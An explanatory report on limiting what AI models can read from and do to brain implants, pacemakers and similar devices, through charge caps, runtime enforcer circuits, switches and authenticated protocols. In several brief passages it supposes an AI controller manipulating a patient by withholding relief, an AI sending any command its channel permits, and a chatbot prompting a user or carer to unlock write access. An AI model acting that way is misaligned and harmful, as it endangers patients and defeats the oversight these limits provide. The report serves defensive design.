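# Enforcing hardware and protocol limits on AI access to brain implants and other connected systems

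## What would it mean to limit an AI's access to a brain implant?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both, and exchanges data with a computer. People with paralysis use implanted BCIs to move a cursor, type, speak through a synthetic voice or close a robotic glove. A much larger group, many of them with Parkinson's disease, have implants that send electrical pulses deep into the brain. These implants have always relied on software. In recent years machine learning has taken over much of that software's work, and a few implants now connect to a general-purpose AI model.

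Limiting an AI's access to a brain implant means fixing in advance what the model can learn from the brain and what it can do to the brain, in a way that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Engineers can build these limits into the implant, the protocol that carries messages to and from it, or the chips that run the model. They can limit access to insulin pumps, pacemakers and other connected machines in the same three places, and some of these machines have a longer record of attacks than brain implants do.

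### From the electrode to the data centre and back

The path begins with a voltage that electrodes pick up from nerve cells. How close the electrodes get to the cells varies by maker. Neuralink uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the brain, and a unit named N1 sits in the skull, as Silverman (2026) describes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. NEO, a coin-sized Chinese implant, keeps its electrodes on the brain's protective outer layer, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Synchron, a New York company, has its device inserted through the jugular vein, without opening the skull. The review *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that four severely paralysed people used the device at home for up to a year.

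The implant amplifies the voltage at its electrodes, turns it into numbers and sends data by radio to a paired phone or computer. The electrodes produce far more data than the user means to convey. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a 2020 survey of implant designs that includes HALO, a research processor that samples 96 channels 30,000 times a second at 16 bits a sample, or about 46 million bits a second. Neuralink's faster participants steer a cursor at around 10 bits a second, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The two figures come from different devices, but this hardly affects the comparison because they differ by a factor of more than a million.

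A decoder, usually a neural network, turns the raw recording into a command. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing site, describes one for speech. It counts nerve-cell firings on 192 channels in 50-millisecond slices and estimates which speech sound the person is attempting. A language model then assembles the estimates into sentences at 62 words a minute, with roughly one word in four wrong. Almost all of the raw recording is therefore unnecessary for the command, but it can still reveal things about the person. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. A decoder built in 2035 may be able to extract a great deal from a recording that reveals little today.

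The phone or computer can send a signal on to an AI model in a data centre, and this has happened with at least one implant. In November 2026, Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* reported that a participant in VOICE, Neuralink's speech trial, had used his implant to give commands to an agent that is built on the chatbot Grok and carries out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has tried this prototype with one person and has published no figures on its speed or reliability. As far as the article indicates, Grok receives the decoded command and not the implant's recording.

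Software can send signals back into the brain through stimulation. In closed-loop stimulation, it continuously adjusts the pulses in response to recorded brain activity. In adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, for example, an algorithm measures the strength of a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second in a small region deep in the brain, and raises or lowers the voltage or frequency of the pulses to match. According to the MIT essay, each of these decisions takes under 10 milliseconds. A round trip to a distant data centre would usually take longer, which is one reason the algorithm runs in the implant, where limited power keeps it simple. No implant in human use appears to send its recordings to a remote AI model that then controls the stimulation.

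An AI model could also take a slower route, through the wireless connection clinicians use to adjust implants. SCALO, a newer research design that Schroder and colleagues discuss, would let clinicians watch data in real time and reprogram the device in response. An AI model with a clinician's login could do anything the clinician can, including changing the settings that govern every pulse, without having to time any pulse itself.

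Read access is permission to receive data from a device, and write access is permission to change what it does. Both come in degrees. Permission to read the command "move the cursor left" is much narrower than permission to read the 46 million bits behind it. Write access ranges from adjusting one setting within a range set by a clinician to replacing the device's software, which makes it possible to change every other permission.

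Some influence requires little or no access to the implant. *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a November 2025 feature in Scientific American, describes a Neuralink participant who cannot speak and who converses at normal speed because Grok suggests and drafts his replies. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, argues in the feature that a chatbot which mediates everything a person says will also shape how that person thinks. If she is right, an AI could change a user's mind through the suggestions the user reads, without write access to the implant, and limits on stimulation would not prevent it.

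### Where a limit can sit

Early implants had strict limits without anyone having to design them in. Schroder and colleagues note that these implants were single-purpose circuits that ran one medical function in a loop, and no message could make them do anything else. Newer devices accept software changes after surgery, which benefits patients but also removed the old restriction as a side effect.

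A hardware limit is a constraint set by physical circuitry, such as an output stage that cannot deliver more than a certain current, and software alone cannot lift it. A software limit is a number stored in memory, so anyone with write access to that memory can change it. The MIT essay proposes that an algorithm tuning stimulation should stay inside a pre-approved envelope of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review whenever it strays outside. Whether this would stop a hostile controller depends entirely on whether the manufacturer builds the envelope into the circuitry or the software. However, a hardware limit is difficult to change after implantation. Schroder and colleagues give implants a working life of 12 to 15 years without physical access, so if a ceiling turns out to be too low for a patient whose disease has progressed, raising it means another operation.

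A communication protocol can also limit access, but only if the receiving device refuses messages that break its rules. Schroder and colleagues write that older medical devices instead treat any access as authorised. They recommend two separate logins. One can only view data, and the patient or clinician may use it from various devices. The other can change settings, works only from trusted devices and is used only when needed. An AI model that interprets symptoms could then be given only the viewing login.

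Limits on the AI's side depend on features of the chips that run it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which lets a distant party check both. Commercial AI chips already offer versions of TEEs and attestation, but TEEs are known to leak information through side channels, which are physical effects such as timing, power use or radio emission. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed addition to AI chips, would go further by checking compliance with rules on how the chip is used, and could also enforce them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware, places FlexHEG among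 those that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

These places differ in what information a rule can use. A circuit in the implant can cap a current regardless of who requested it or why. This makes the cap robust but rather blunt, because the circuit will pass a harmful pattern of pulses as long as each pulse is within bounds. A protocol rule can distinguish senders and types of command, but it cannot distinguish a stolen login from a legitimate one. An AI chip's circuits can count operations and check software signatures, but they cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the output will go to a brain. Ansari adds that most of the mechanisms in the survey target the training of large models, whereas a model that decodes speech or tunes a stimulator is already trained and in use.

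### Brain implants in late 2026

Estimates of how many people have had an implanted BCI vary with what reviewers count. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites two earlier reviews. One counted 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and the other, using broader criteria, counted 214 patients. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review from 2025, identified 80 people. In November 2025, Scientific American put the figure at roughly 90 over two decades, including at least 13 Neuralink patients. Neuralink now claims more than 30, and 32 patients took part in the trials of NEO. The total for implants that control a computer or a prosthesis seems to be between one hundred and a few hundred people.

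Nearly everyone with a brain implant has one that stimulates the brain. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has treated more than 244,000 patients since American regulators first approved it in 1997. Most of them presumably had devices with fixed settings, since adaptive stimulation is recent. AI companies have focused on implants that read brain activity, which hardly any of these patients have.

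Implants that read brain signals are moving out of the laboratory. China's regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls this the first market approval anywhere for an implantable BCI in the highest-risk device class. In July, a person in Shanghai who had been paralysed in a car accident ten years earlier received the first commercial unit. China Daily describes a system in which signals go only from the brain to a robotic glove. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review the same month, as Qi (2026) reports in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*. In the United States, Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a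 device. Silverman notes that the company gave neither the number of participants nor the duration, and that the implant remains investigational.

These devices still have a narrow range of uses, but those uses are no longer trivial. Some of Neuralink's participants type at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes work on decoding speech and gesture at the same time with three participants in the BRAVO trial in San Francisco. A few research BCIs also write to the brain, stimulating the cortex to return a sense of touch. Neuralink's stimulating product, Blindsight, would feed camera images to the visual cortex of blind people, but no human has received it, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

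AI models already operate at several points on the path. Decoders are the oldest case, and they are growing. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company now trains its models on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. It also reports that a model transferred from one participant to another, with 99% of its parameters frozen, outperformed the second person's existing decoder. Synchron is building general models of brain activity with the chip company NVIDIA. Synchron's researchers say, in unpublished work, that they can detect an error signal slightly before the user realizes they have chosen the wrong option. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, told Scientific American that the company must now decide what to do with that signal, because correcting the mistake automatically would mean acting on the user's behalf.

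Regulators have begun to address the AI component specifically. China has approved a standard for BCIs that process brain signals with AI, which takes effect on 1 September 2027. *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*, in Global Times, reports that the standard governs the collection, annotation, storage and quality of data. Such rules help make decoders accurate, but restricting what an AI model may do with a working implant is a separate matter.

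### What can go wrong, and from where

A threat model states who the adversary is, what access it has and what resources it can use. Calling a device secure means very little without one. Schroder and colleagues built theirs around a typical patient with a wireless implant and began with four types of access, taken from an international scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Physical access means having the device in hand. Local access is a direct connection to it, including through the patient's own paired phone. Local adjacent access comes from another machine on the same network, and network access comes from anywhere beyond that network.

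Their list of consequences is short enough to give whole.

| Consequence | What happens | Only with BCIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft or loss | An attacker steals, corrupts or locks up data | No |
| Device disabled | The implant stops working, and repair or reset may need surgery | Partially |
| Physiological takeover | The device performs an unwanted action on a remote command | No |
| Unwanted movement | The device makes the patient move | Yes |
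| Undesired stimulation | The device wrongly applies current to the brain | Yes |
| Incorrect vision processing | The device adds or removes images | Yes |
| Incorrect speech synthesis | The device adds or omits words | Yes |

Schroder and colleagues also marked whether AI amplifies each risk, but they answered yes seven times, so their answers do little to rank the risks. Sorting them by the access they require is more useful. Theft needs only read access, while disabling the implant, moving the patient and stimulating the brain all need write access to the device. False speech fits neither group, because a fault or an intruder in the phone, or in a remote language model, could produce words the patient didn't intend while the implant worked perfectly.

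The entry points also differ. Someone with physical access can read unencrypted data in the implant's storage, while a faulty or malicious software update arrives locally, through the paired phone. An adversary can use any of the three remaining routes to intercept data or change settings without permission. Encryption would help with interception, but only HALO had it among the eight designs in the 2020 survey. However, several of the others were research chips, and the information is now six years old.

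This model describes the average patient, whose likely attacker is an opportunist of modest skill. Its designers concede that state-backed groups may develop threats it does not capture. It also largely excludes physical access, which is reasonable because the device is inside the patient's skull. Physical access can't be excluded for chips in a data centre, because the party under restriction typically owns the hardware and can open it whenever it likes.

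Ansari starts from that opposite case and sorts attackers into tiers. Commercial actors want to escape licence fees or reporting duties, and would mostly attack software and licence checks rather than the chips themselves. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can physically attack some chips with tools sold on the open market. States can take a chip apart and alter it in semiconductor laboratories, but even they could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari argues that the more serious danger from a state is a compromise in design, packaging or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

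Neither scheme includes the patient, the implant's maker or the AI model. The adversaries below are those from both schemes plus these three.

| Adversary | Access | Budget | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal or other non-state group | Network or paired phone; for the best-funded, physical possession of some AI chips | From cheap ready-made tools to a commercial laboratory | Ransom, saleable data, use of restricted hardware |
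| Commercial actor | Data feeds it already receives; AI chips it owns | Anything below the cost of complying | Data to sell or train on, lower costs |
| State | All four types, plus the supply chain | Specialised laboratories and years of staff time | Intelligence, military advantage, escape from a treaty |
| Device's owner or maker | Legitimate logins; for the maker, control of updates | Very little needed | More function than the rules allow; data; cheaper products |
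| AI system | Whatever logins and channels people have given it | Its operator's computing power | None required beyond a badly specified goal |

Criminal interest is easy to document outside neurotechnology. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks between January and September 2025, nearly 50% more than a year earlier, with attackers turning towards richer targets. They expect attackers to target medical implants and their makers, but this is a forecast, and they report no ransom case involving a BCI. They also note that tools for basic physical interference with a chip now cost less than a few hundred dollars, although the attacker has to be within about a metre.

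A company may not need to break into a device to get brain data. A 2024 analysis of 30 companies that sell consumer headsets, which record brain activity through the scalp, found that nearly all had complete control over their users' data. According to Scientific American, which reports the finding, most of them may sell it. A limit on read access would therefore have to apply to the company that wrote the terms of service.

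States have also shown interest. The MIT essay cites research showing that the United States and China treat BCIs as technology with military uses, and Schroder and colleagues expect prominent individuals to face more targeted attacks than ordinary patients. A state would have reason to put more effort into attacking one such person's implant than any criminal could justify.

Treating owners and makers as adversaries is awkward because the security is also meant to serve them. A patient may want stronger stimulation than the clinician has allowed, and Schroder and colleagues list patients among those who could cause unwanted changes if their permissions are too wide. But they also insist that the patient must be able to reset or block a login, and a limit that locked patients out of their own implants would be hard to justify. The problem with makers is simpler and more troubling, because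 checks on an update confirm only that it came from the maker intact and offer no protection against an update the maker should not have sent.

The four access types describe routes for an intruder, so they fit an AI system badly. A model that decodes speech or tunes a stimulator already has access, through a channel built for it. It could do harm by misreading a signal. The MIT essay warns that decoders can assign high confidence to the wrong output when fatigue, medication or ageing electrodes change the data, and that a controller which keeps learning may drift away from the behaviour its makers tested. A model could also do harm by pursuing a goal that its designers got wrong, or because a criminal or a state had taken control of it. How far current systems would work against a restriction on their own initiative is an empirical question. When designing the limit, it is useful to assume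 that the model will send any message its channel permits, at machine speed and for as long as it runs.

### Impossible, costly or detectable

Some limits make a violation impossible, and others only make it difficult or make sure somebody finds out. People who propose limits on AI hardware often don't distinguish between these, and Ansari complains of policy papers that treat a chip as either "tamper-proof" or not.

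A limit can make an action strictly impossible, but this is rare. An implant with no circuit for driving current into its electrodes cannot stimulate, whoever sends the command, and the 2020 survey lists three designs with recording channels and no stimulation channels. A saboteur in the factory might still have added the circuit, and a surgeon could replace the implant with another. An action is therefore only impossible for an adversary with a particular kind of access. Such a limit may well be enough against a remote AI model with no accomplice in the operating theatre.

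When an adversary can get hold of the hardware, the usual standard for tamper resistance is how much it would cost to physically alter it. For commercial and non-state actors, Ansari proposes that breaking the limit should cost more than obeying it. Against states, the survey instead calls for tamper-evident hardware, which is impossible to alter without leaving traces that an inspector can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a fair chance of noticing.

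This standard makes sense for AI chips but works poorly for implants. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, so an attack that is very expensive per chip becomes too expensive in total. An attacker who targets one particular person's brain has to pay only once. Detection may also come too late. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a rack of chips may still be able to prevent the owner's intended use of them, but by the time a log entry shows that an implant delivered the wrong current, the patient has already received it. Copied recordings can't be recalled either, and they will reveal more over time.

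Detection also deters only those with something to lose. A company has a licence and a reputation, and a state that has signed a treaty has at least some interest in appearing to keep it. An anonymous criminal abroad has none of these, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system, as distinct from the people who run it. For write access, the most useful limits are therefore those that act before the implant delivers current, and these are mostly in the device. But if a maker misuses recordings it lawfully receives, a record that outsiders can audit may be the best protection available.

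## How can a device limit what an AI does to it?

The strictest way to stop an AI model from stimulating a brain is to leave out the stimulation circuit, which may also benefit the maker commercially. Schroder and colleagues note that European law puts medical BCIs in its highest risk class but places those that can only monitor the brain in a lower one. But a paralysed user who later wants stimulation to restore a sense of touch would need another implant, and for a Parkinson's patient the stimulation is the whole treatment. Devices that have to stimulate need some other limit, and the best-studied one is a ceiling on electrical charge.

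### Capping current and charge

Too much stimulation can injure brain tissue. Researchers suspect that the electrode's metal dissolves into toxic products, or that over-excited nerve cells produce toxins of their own, according to *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*. The usual measure of the risk is charge density, which is the charge in one pulse divided by the exposed area of the electrode:

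charge density = current × pulse width ÷ electrode area

A contact on a clinical deep-brain electrode has an area of 0.06 cm². A pulse of 3 milliamperes (mA) lasting 90 microseconds (µs) delivers 0.27 microcoulombs (µC) through it, a charge density of 4.5 µC/cm². This setting is realistic, since *A New Implantable Closed-Loop Clinical Neural Interface* reports that Parkinson's symptoms stop improving at about 3 mA for a patient with average electrical resistance.

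The most widely used limit on charge density is 30 µC/cm² per pulse, which comes from animal studies. *Benchtop and bedside validation of a low-cost programmable cortical stimulator* traces it to the first deep brain stimulator approved in the United States, and describes a research BCI that applies the same limit. The BCI calculates the charge density of every setting the operator requests. If the result is too high, it locks until the operator changes the setting. On the 0.06 cm² contact, the limit allows 1.8 µC per pulse. For a 90 µs pulse, that is 20 mA, almost seven times the current in the example.

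Shannon's equation, the standard formula for tissue damage, takes the total charge into account as well:

log D = k − log Q

D is the charge density in µC/cm², Q is the charge per pulse in µC, and k marks the boundary between safe and unsafe stimulation. Estimates of k run from 1.5 to 2.0. The equation makes the risk depend on D multiplied by Q, so a large electrode has to stay at a lower density than a small one. For the 3 mA pulse the product is about 1.2, which corresponds to a k of 0.08 and is far below the boundary. For the 20 mA pulse it is 54, or a k of 1.73, which falls inside the uncertain band. On this contact, then, the familiar ceiling of 30 µC/cm² leaves no guaranteed margin. *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System* solves Shannon's equation for current, and the same step gives these maximum currents for the 0.06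 cm² contact:

| Pulse width | Ceiling of 30 µC/cm² | Shannon, k = 1.5 | Shannon, k = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 µs | 30 mA | 23 mA | 41 mA |
| 90 µs | 20 mA | 15 mA | 27 mA |
| 450 µs | 4 mA | 3 mA | 5 mA |

Commercial deep brain stimulators can deliver up to 25 mA in pulses of 10 to 450 µs. At 60 µs, the usual width for Parkinson's disease, it would take 30 mA to reach the 30 µC/cm² ceiling, which is more than the device can deliver. At 450 µs it would take only 4 mA. A circuit that limits only current would therefore have to stop at 4 mA to respect the charge limit at every pulse width. It would be cheap to build but would probably leave many patients undertreated. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala does not affect motricity* cites an average of 7.2 µC/cm² in the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which on this contact means 7.2 mA at 60 µs. A useful cap has to measure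 charge, or limit current and pulse width together.

The science behind these numbers is weaker than their wide use suggests. Shannon's equation is based on data from flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* points out that the equation ignores pulse width, electrode shape and contact material. According to the University of Texas at Dallas' *Neurostim ML*, a tool trained on 47 years of published experiments, the equation is about 65% accurate at predicting damage, compared with about 88% for the tool's own model. The accompanying paper, *NeurostimML*, says that safety assessments rest on a small set of limited studies.

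A charge limit can be too low or too high. Doctors who map brain function before surgery use higher charge densities for short periods, and a tissue examination of 11 sites in three patients found no abnormality after pulses of 52 to 57 µC/cm², according to *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function*. Very small electrodes need a different limit. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* notes that researchers have suggested 4 nanocoulombs (nC) per pulse phase for these electrodes, but that restoring sensation or movement seems to take 3 to 10 nC. A cap at 4 nC could therefore block much of the benefit. Cogan, Ludwig and colleagues (2016) write in *Tissue damage thresholds during therapeutic electrical stimulation* that new therapies are prompting a re-evaluation of the established thresholds.

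Implants with many electrodes also need limits on total current, because currents that are acceptable individually can add up to too much. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that turn camera images into stimulation patterns for artificial vision. For a retinal implant with 225 electrodes, they set limits of 0.628 µC per electrode, 6 mA in total at any instant and 100 electrodes active at once. For an implant in the visual cortex with 60 electrodes in use, the limits were 20.4 nC, 3.6 mA and 30 electrodes. Their software repeatedly altered the input images and recorded every output that exceeded a limit.

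The tests found many different violations in both types of model. These are less alarming because the tests ran on computers and most of the models had no safety limits in their training. But they show that an AI system can request unsafe stimulation without hostile intent. Existing devices typically clip, rescale or drop such requests. Downing and colleagues object that this hides whether the model behaved safely, so a faulty model can stay in use as long as the device's limits work. A device that counted the requests it refused would give clinicians some warning of a faulty model.

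### What a cap lets through

A charge limit protects tissue, but stimulation can strongly affect a person without harming tissue. In *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, electrical pulses to a region on the inner surface of the brain made patients grasp with their hands. Apart from a visual reaction in two patients, the grasping took 18 to 54 µC/cm². The lower part of that range is below the 30 µC/cm² limit, so a device that enforced the limit perfectly could still close someone's hand.

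The same pulse can be treatment or manipulation depending on where it goes, when it arrives and whether the patient agreed to it. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* simulates attacks on a model of mouse visual cortex and defines them by which nerve cells they affect and when. A limit on charge would not check either the target or the timing.

Tighter limits for each patient would narrow the gap between the current a device allows and the current the patient can tolerate. Clinicians already collect the information needed when they set up a deep brain stimulator. They test each contact separately, raising the current in steps of 0.2 to 0.5 mA until the patient improves or has a side effect. Side effects can appear well below the tissue limit of 20 mA. If one appears at 3.8 mA, a ceiling of 3.5 mA for that contact would remove more than four-fifths of the range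 that the tissue limit allows. The clinician could also fix the pulse width at 60 µs and cap the frequency at 200 pulses a second, since higher frequencies bring no notable improvement.

Even a ceiling on stimulation set for the individual patient would not rule out manipulation. A controller that had learned to discourage a behavior could withhold relief whenever the patient did it, without ever approaching the ceiling. A minimum level of stimulation would prevent the crudest version of this, so each patient probably needs a floor as well as a ceiling. However, adaptive stimulation is useful because it varies, and any range wide enough for the treatment leaves some room for misuse.

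Someone also has to be able to change these limits as the disease progresses. A reasonable arrangement would have two layers, with the tissue limit built into circuitry that nobody can alter and the patient's own limits stored in a small memory that only a clinician can rewrite, with the patient present. The AI would adjust stimulation within the patient's limits. The patient could switch to a standard setting at any time but could not raise the upper limit alone. The maker's software updates should not be able to change this memory either, because the patient's limits would then be ordinary software limits. This arrangement places a lot of trust in the clinician, who may come to rely on an AI model's advice about where to set the limits.

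### A circuit that checks every command

Unlike a simple cap, a separate monitor circuit can take earlier events into account, which matters when the danger depends on timing. Computer scientists call this technique runtime enforcement and have developed it in most detail for pacemakers.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed it after software failures had led to recalls of pacemakers and other implants. Their enforcer sits between the heart and the pacemaker, and every signal passes through it in both directions. In each cycle it reads the heart's signals, corrects them if necessary and passes them to the pacemaker. It then does the same with the pacemaker's response before anything reaches the heart. It leaves the finer points of treatment to the pacemaker and steps in only when one of five "life or death" rules is about to fail:

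- The pacemaker must not stimulate the upper and lower chambers at the same moment.
- A lower-chamber beat, natural or artificial, must follow an upper-chamber beat within a set time.
- An upper-chamber beat must follow a lower-chamber beat within a set time.
- After a lower-chamber beat, the next may come only after a minimum interval.
- After a lower-chamber beat, the next must come before a maximum interval runs out.

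The enforcer can apply the first and fourth rules by blocking a pulse. For the others, it must produce a pulse when the pacemaker has failed to send one, which no cap can do. In one worked example, the pacemaker requests four pulses in quick succession and only two reach the heart.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) sets out formal conditions that an enforcer must meet. Every signal it releases must obey the rules. It must react at once, without holding a signal back to see what comes next. It must also intervene as little as possible, so that a controller that already follows the rules works exactly as it would without the enforcer. An earlier design, a wearable device that read the heart's rhythm through the skin, fell short of this because it only sounded an alarm when the timing was wrong. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware*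 (2019) argues that an attack could succeed before anyone responded to the alarm, and proposes custom hardware for each patient instead.

For the hardware version, Roop (2021) reports in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* that his group compiled the five rules into a circuit of 343 logic elements on a small programmable chip. The circuit could add as little as 206 nanoseconds of delay. At the slow clock speed the group assumed to save power, the delay was 20 microseconds, which is negligible next to a heartbeat and short next to the 10 milliseconds an adaptive brain stimulator may take to make a decision. The group estimated that the circuit would use 0.07 milliwatts.

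A verification program also checked, in 0.08 seconds, that no input could ever make the circuit break a rule. When the group merged all five rules into one, the same check took 12.6 seconds, which suggests that verification could become difficult for a device with many more rules. These results come from design software and a general-purpose chip, and an implant in a patient might perform differently.

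Enforcers are built in hardware because they have complete power over the device. Roop calls them "omnipotent" and warns that a faulty or compromised one could be catastrophic. Software can be changed later, whereas a maker can build a circuit that is permanent and small enough to check completely. Roop also argues that the enforcer makes the system more reliable because it takes over if the pacemaker fails. But the patient then depends on the enforcer and has only a basic rhythm to fall back on.

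It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the brain. The pacemaker version handles four signals, each either on or off, and cardiologists know what intervals keep a heart going. A brain stimulator varies its current continuously, and there is no comparable set of rules for a healthy mood or a voluntary movement. The 2026 work helps with continuous current by extending the theory to continuously changing quantities, but the lack of rules is a gap in neuroscience. An enforcer for a brain implant could usefully limit charge per second, require rest periods or forbid sudden jumps in current, but none of these limits would identify a pattern that changes what the patient wants.

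*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which deals with industrial machinery, argues that correcting signals in both directions also scales poorly to networks of controllers, because every enforcer must know the state of all relevant signals. This would be a problem for a patient whose implants in several parts of the body work together.

### One-way links, switches and safe modes

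A maker can also restrict how commands reach the device. A recording implant could have a radio transmitter but no receiver, so that it sends data to an AI model and cannot receive anything back. The implant could then never receive new settings or software fixes, although the decoder on the phone could still improve. This design suits a simple implant that leaves the difficult work to outside computers. It does not protect the recordings, all of which still leave the head.

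Closed-loop stimulation by an outside AI model requires data to travel in both directions, so a one-way link prevents it. The implant could still run the loop itself, taking measurements, choosing and delivering the stimulation, and sending the model a record of what it did. If the model found a better setting, a clinician would have to agree to enter it through a separate channel.

A one-way link does not isolate a device completely. Bagley and colleagues describe ways to extract information from devices with no data connection, and to disturb them from close by. A recording implant must also take input from the brain. Schroder and colleagues cite research showing that changes in a user's surroundings can make a BCI produce unwanted output.

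If a device must accept new settings occasionally, a physical switch can block write access the rest of the time. The switch has to cut the power to the receiver or the connection to the memory. If it only reports its position to the software, whoever controls the software can ignore the switch. Greene and Hair (2020) describe a product of this type for pacemakers, which allows communication only when companion hardware activates it. Both are executives of Tueor Technologies, the company behind the product, and they offer no test results. Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, went further and had his heart implant taken offline to thwart hackers.

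A switch of this kind would be a serious obstacle to a remote AI model, because the model cannot physically press it. But while the switch is closed to give a clinician access, anyone else who can reach the receiver may also have access, so the switch should reopen automatically after a few minutes. Someone who is completely paralysed cannot operate it and must trust a carer to do so. A model that drafts a user's conversations could also easily prompt the user or the carer to press it.

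All these measures rely on the device being able to work on its own. A safe mode is a basic service that the implant provides without a network or an AI model, such as the pacemaker enforcer's minimum rhythm. For a deep brain stimulator, it could be the fixed settings that a clinician chose before switching on the adaptive algorithm. A recording implant could fall back on a simple decoder in the paired computer, so that the user could still control the cursor but not use the chatbot.

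The choice of safe mode depends on what happens when stimulation stops. The research stimulator that locks when a setting is too high suits an experiment in which stopping harms nobody. The same response could kill a patient with a pacemaker or bring back the symptoms of a patient with Parkinson's. An attacker or a faulty model may also trigger the safe mode by sending one forbidden command after another, so the patient has to be able to tolerate that mode for days, until somebody finds the cause.

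### Heat, emergencies and surgery

Every extra circuit uses power, and an implant turns most of its power into heat. The 2020 survey of implant designs that Schroder and colleagues reprint uses 15 mW as the safety limit. Two of the eight designs exceeded it, including Neuralink's, and neither had any stimulation channels. The pacemaker enforcer uses 0.07 mW, only about half of one per cent of that limit.

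Battery drain is more of a concern. The 3 mA pulses in the earlier example, at 100 a second through a typical resistance of 1,000 ohms, average about 0.08 mW. An enforcer that used as much power as the programmable chip would need nearly as much as the stimulation it monitors. A purpose-built circuit would probably need less, but no measurement from an implant is available to confirm this.

No design fully resolves the conflict between keeping intruders out and letting doctors in during an emergency. An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital that has neither the right login nor the companion key, while the implant is doing harm or interfering with treatment. The device could give access to anybody close to the patient, and Roop lists a proposal that uses ultrasound to check the distance. He also warns that such controls can be bypassed. A phone on the bedside table is also close to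 the patient, and it may be running an AI model. Emergency access is safer if it can only put the device into its safe mode. A doctor could then stop a harmful pattern without a key, and an intruder with the same access could only return the patient to standard treatment.

The most serious drawback of a permanent limit is that correcting a wrong one means another operation. Formal verification reduces the risk of a mistake in the circuit, but it cannot establish that the rules were right. A perfectly built enforcer with the wrong minimum interval would overrule a correct pacemaker for as long as it stayed in the chest. This is a good reason to put very little into permanent circuitry. A ceiling on charge belongs there because no treatment should need to exceed it, provided the maker accounts for the uncertainty about tissue damage when setting it. Limits that follow a patient's symptoms have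 to remain adjustable, so an adversary can try to obtain whatever is needed to adjust them, whether a login, a key or the cooperation of a person.

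## How can a communication protocol limit what an AI may read or send?

A protocol can limit an AI model only by having the implant refuse some messages. Suppose a model in a data centre tunes the deep brain stimulator of a patient with Parkinson's disease. It sends commands through the patient's phone, such as one to raise the current on one contact from 2.4 to 2.6 mA. The implant must check each command itself, because an intruder who controlled the phone could make the phone approve anything.

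### One command, seven checks

The implant first needs to verify who is contacting it. It can send a random number for the model's operator to sign with a secret key, then check the signature with the matching public key. Without this step, anyone who can reach the implant's radio can send it commands. The implant should prove its own identity too, or a counterfeit could collect data meant for the real one. For this purpose, Bagley and colleagues recommend that makers give each device its own credential in the factory. Identity checks don't stop an attacker from relaying messages between an implant and a distant phone, because both devices are genuine. Version 6.0 of the Bluetooth standard counters this by measuring the distance between the two devices.

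The implant should also check authorisation, because a genuine sender may lack permission for a particular action. If the model's login only allows viewing, the implant should refuse any change the model requests, even after verifying the model's identity. A device that skips this check gives every authenticated sender full control, so an intruder only needs to steal the least protected login.

A signature proves who wrote a command but not when. In a replay attack, an intruder records a valid command and sends it again later. If the command was "raise the current by 0.2 mA", five replays add 1 mA. The sender can prevent this by including a counter in the signed text, so the implant can reject any number it has already received. Sending the target value also helps, because "set the current to 2.6 mA" has the same effect however often it arrives. That command still needs a counter, because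 a replay weeks later could undo a reduction the clinician had since made. Signals from the brain need the same protection. Bagley and colleagues note that a recorded session can pass for live brain activity, and that many systems in use have no defence against this.

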